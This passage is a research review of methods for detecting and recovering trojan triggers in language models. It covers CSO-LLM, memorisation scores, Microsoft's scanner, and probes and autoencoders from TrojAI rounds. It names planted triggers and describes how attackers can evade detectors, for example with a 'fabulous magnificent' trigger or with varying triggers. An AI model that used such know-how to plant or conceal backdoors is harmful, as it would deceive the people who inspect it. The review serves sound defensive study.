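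Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replace the list with a penalty. They consider language models that act as classifiers and answer with a single token. For a candidate trigger z and a suspected target class t, they minimise

J = M + λ·C

M is the average probability of the correct class minus that of class t, after adding z to inputs from other classes. It is low if z pushes the model strongly towards t. C measures whether z changes the model's activations in the same direction as the natural difference between the input's own class and t. It is the cosine similarity between that change and that difference, averaged over pairs of inputs. "Magnificent" has a high C because it makes the activations for a negative review more like those for a positive one. A planted phrase with a neutral meaning should have a low C.

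In one model trained on film reviews, the trigger was "Tell me seriously". Ranking single tokens by M alone put "Effective" first and "seriously" 830th. Adding the penalty moved "seriously" up to second and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

Li and colleagues tested four models, Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on film-review sentiment and on a set of questions covering seven topics. The trigger they planted was either the phrase "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb", and the poisoned examples had either correct or wrong labels. The table shows how many of the trigger's words each method recovered from Qwen3-0.6B models at the higher poisoning rates, with the results for correct and wrong labels added together.

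| Task and trigger | CSO-LLM | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, three words | 55 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Topics, three words | 59 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Sentiment, one word | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Topics, one word | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |

Results on the other models were similar, and CSO-LLM recovered at least 73% of the words in the longer trigger in every test. However, for Qwen3-4B, the paper reports identical figures on both tasks for CSO-LLM and two of its variants, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

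On the same Qwen3-0.6B models, CSO-LLM detected 79 of 80 trojans and flagged one of 20 clean models. PICCOLO detected 37 of 40 trojans on the sentiment task with no false alarms, although it recovered few of the trigger's words. It detected only 7 of 40 on the topic task. Li and colleagues did their own adaptation of PICCOLO to these models, so it might do better with more tuning.

CSO-LLM has two versions. The one that recovers words took 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with two classes. The other searches over embeddings and took 20 minutes, but it only detects the trojan, without recovering the words.

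Attackers can also exploit the penalty. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, neither version detected any of the ten trojaned models. This attack is easier to notice in other ways, because other positive words also set off the trojan, with a median success rate of 42%. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words stopped the attack. Li and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that write free text.

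### Recovering triggers from memorised text

A language model can memorise parts of its training data, including the attacker's examples. Acharya, Lin and Jha, in *Investigating LLM Memorization* (2024), use this to detect trojans. For the beginning x of a sequence and its continuation y, their score is

P(x, y) · log[P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))]

The score is high if the model assigns a high probability to the whole sequence but a low probability to the continuation without the beginning. A rare trigger followed by a fixed response fits this description. Reese and colleagues report that the method had a perfect AUC in TrojAI's April 2024 round.

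Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, try to recover the trigger itself. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Trojaned models often write out the attacker's training examples.
2. Find strings that appear repeatedly in this text.
3. Put pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts, and rank them by how they affect the model.
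4. Test whether any of the top ten pieces changes the model's answers substantially.

The ranking in step 3 uses three signs of a trigger: the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to it are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. Limiting the search to leaked text avoids trying every combination of tokens.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In trojaned versions of the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. Others needed more of the trigger.

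Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence after the trigger. It detected 36 and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a different trigger, which BAIT cannot do because the response varies. These are the numbers detected in four groups of fixed-response models:

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
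|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 4 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 4 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 77% | 5 of 12 |

BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, so Bullwinkel and colleagues may have tested it on a slightly different set. They also found that BAIT often scored other text higher than the planted response, and in those cases it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious sequence.

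The scanner can be run without knowing the trigger, but its last step depends on the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated text and another for insecure code, so an inspector would need a new test for a different kind of harm. They used the same trigger in all the models they trojaned with a fixed response. They warn that an attacker could use a trigger that varies, or train the model to ignore near copies of the trigger.

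### Probes and sparse autoencoders

An inspector who has examples containing the trigger can look for the trojan directly in the activations. The TrojAI evaluators did this with linear probes on 40 trojaned language models built for the April 2024 round. They computed a direction for the trojan at each layer from average activations, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did for images. The probe scores a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction.

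The probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 when using the best layer for each trojan. The evaluators picked that layer using the test data, which slightly inflates the result. The probes usually reached nearly their best performance by the fourth layer. Their AUC measures how well a probe distinguishes inputs that set off a known trojan from other inputs, so it is not comparable with BAIT's AUC, which measures how well BAIT distinguishes trojaned models from clean ones.

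The AUC depended strongly on where the attacker had put the response in the training examples. It averaged 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The labelling may explain part of this gap, because the evaluators counted a triggered input as harmless if the response did not appear within the next 50 tokens. The probe therefore sometimes had to separate inputs that contained the same trigger.

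The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that ideally each stand for one idea. They trained autoencoders on one clean and one trojaned question-answering model and looked for a feature that represented the trigger, "playfully". They compared which features were active on unrelated words, such as a year, in texts with and without the trigger. At several layers, the two sets of features overlapped less in the trojaned model than in the clean one. But the same happened when they replaced the trigger with "talkative", a word with no connection to the trojan, so they could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the trigger.

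*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* attempts the harder task of working out an unknown trigger from a model's internals. It considers triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Its methods recovered the triggers of simple, artificial trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Perfect scores and a "security crisis"

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and new triggers are so subtle. But four teams had a perfect AUC in Reese and colleagues' own April 2024 round, and BAIT also scored 1.00 on a revised version at its first attempt, without tuning.

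The round was much easier than the problem Reese and colleagues describe. Every trigger and every response was a fixed sequence of tokens, which suits both BAIT and the memorisation score.

The evaluators later ran the best detector from each of the four teams on 12 trojaned models they had excluded because none of the models' triggers reached the required 95% success rate. The AUCs varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. BAIT's bound gives one reason to expect this, since the guaranteed probability of the last of ten tokens falls from 0.78 to 0.27 if α falls from 0.8 to 0.3.

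Weaker trojans were not always harder to detect. In an August 2023 round of question-answering models, the evaluators made the same comparison using all submitted detectors, and the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. The planted responses in that round were also much less reliable than those in the official test set. The size of the drop in the later test is uncertain because that test had only 12 weak models.

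Purdue's and SRI's detectors both ranked the models perfectly, but a buyer would still have to choose a threshold for calling a model trojaned. The detectors' probabilities were far from certain. SRI's had a cross-entropy of 0.28, which is about what a detector would score if it gave the right answer a probability of 76% every time. Purdue's had a cross-entropy of 0.32.

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both found most of the fixed-response trojans in models outside the competition, so "obsolete" is too strong for detectors of this kind. The warning is better supported for triggers based on meaning and for responses that vary. Reese and colleagues also list reasoning models and AI agents among the systems that the programme did not adequately cover.
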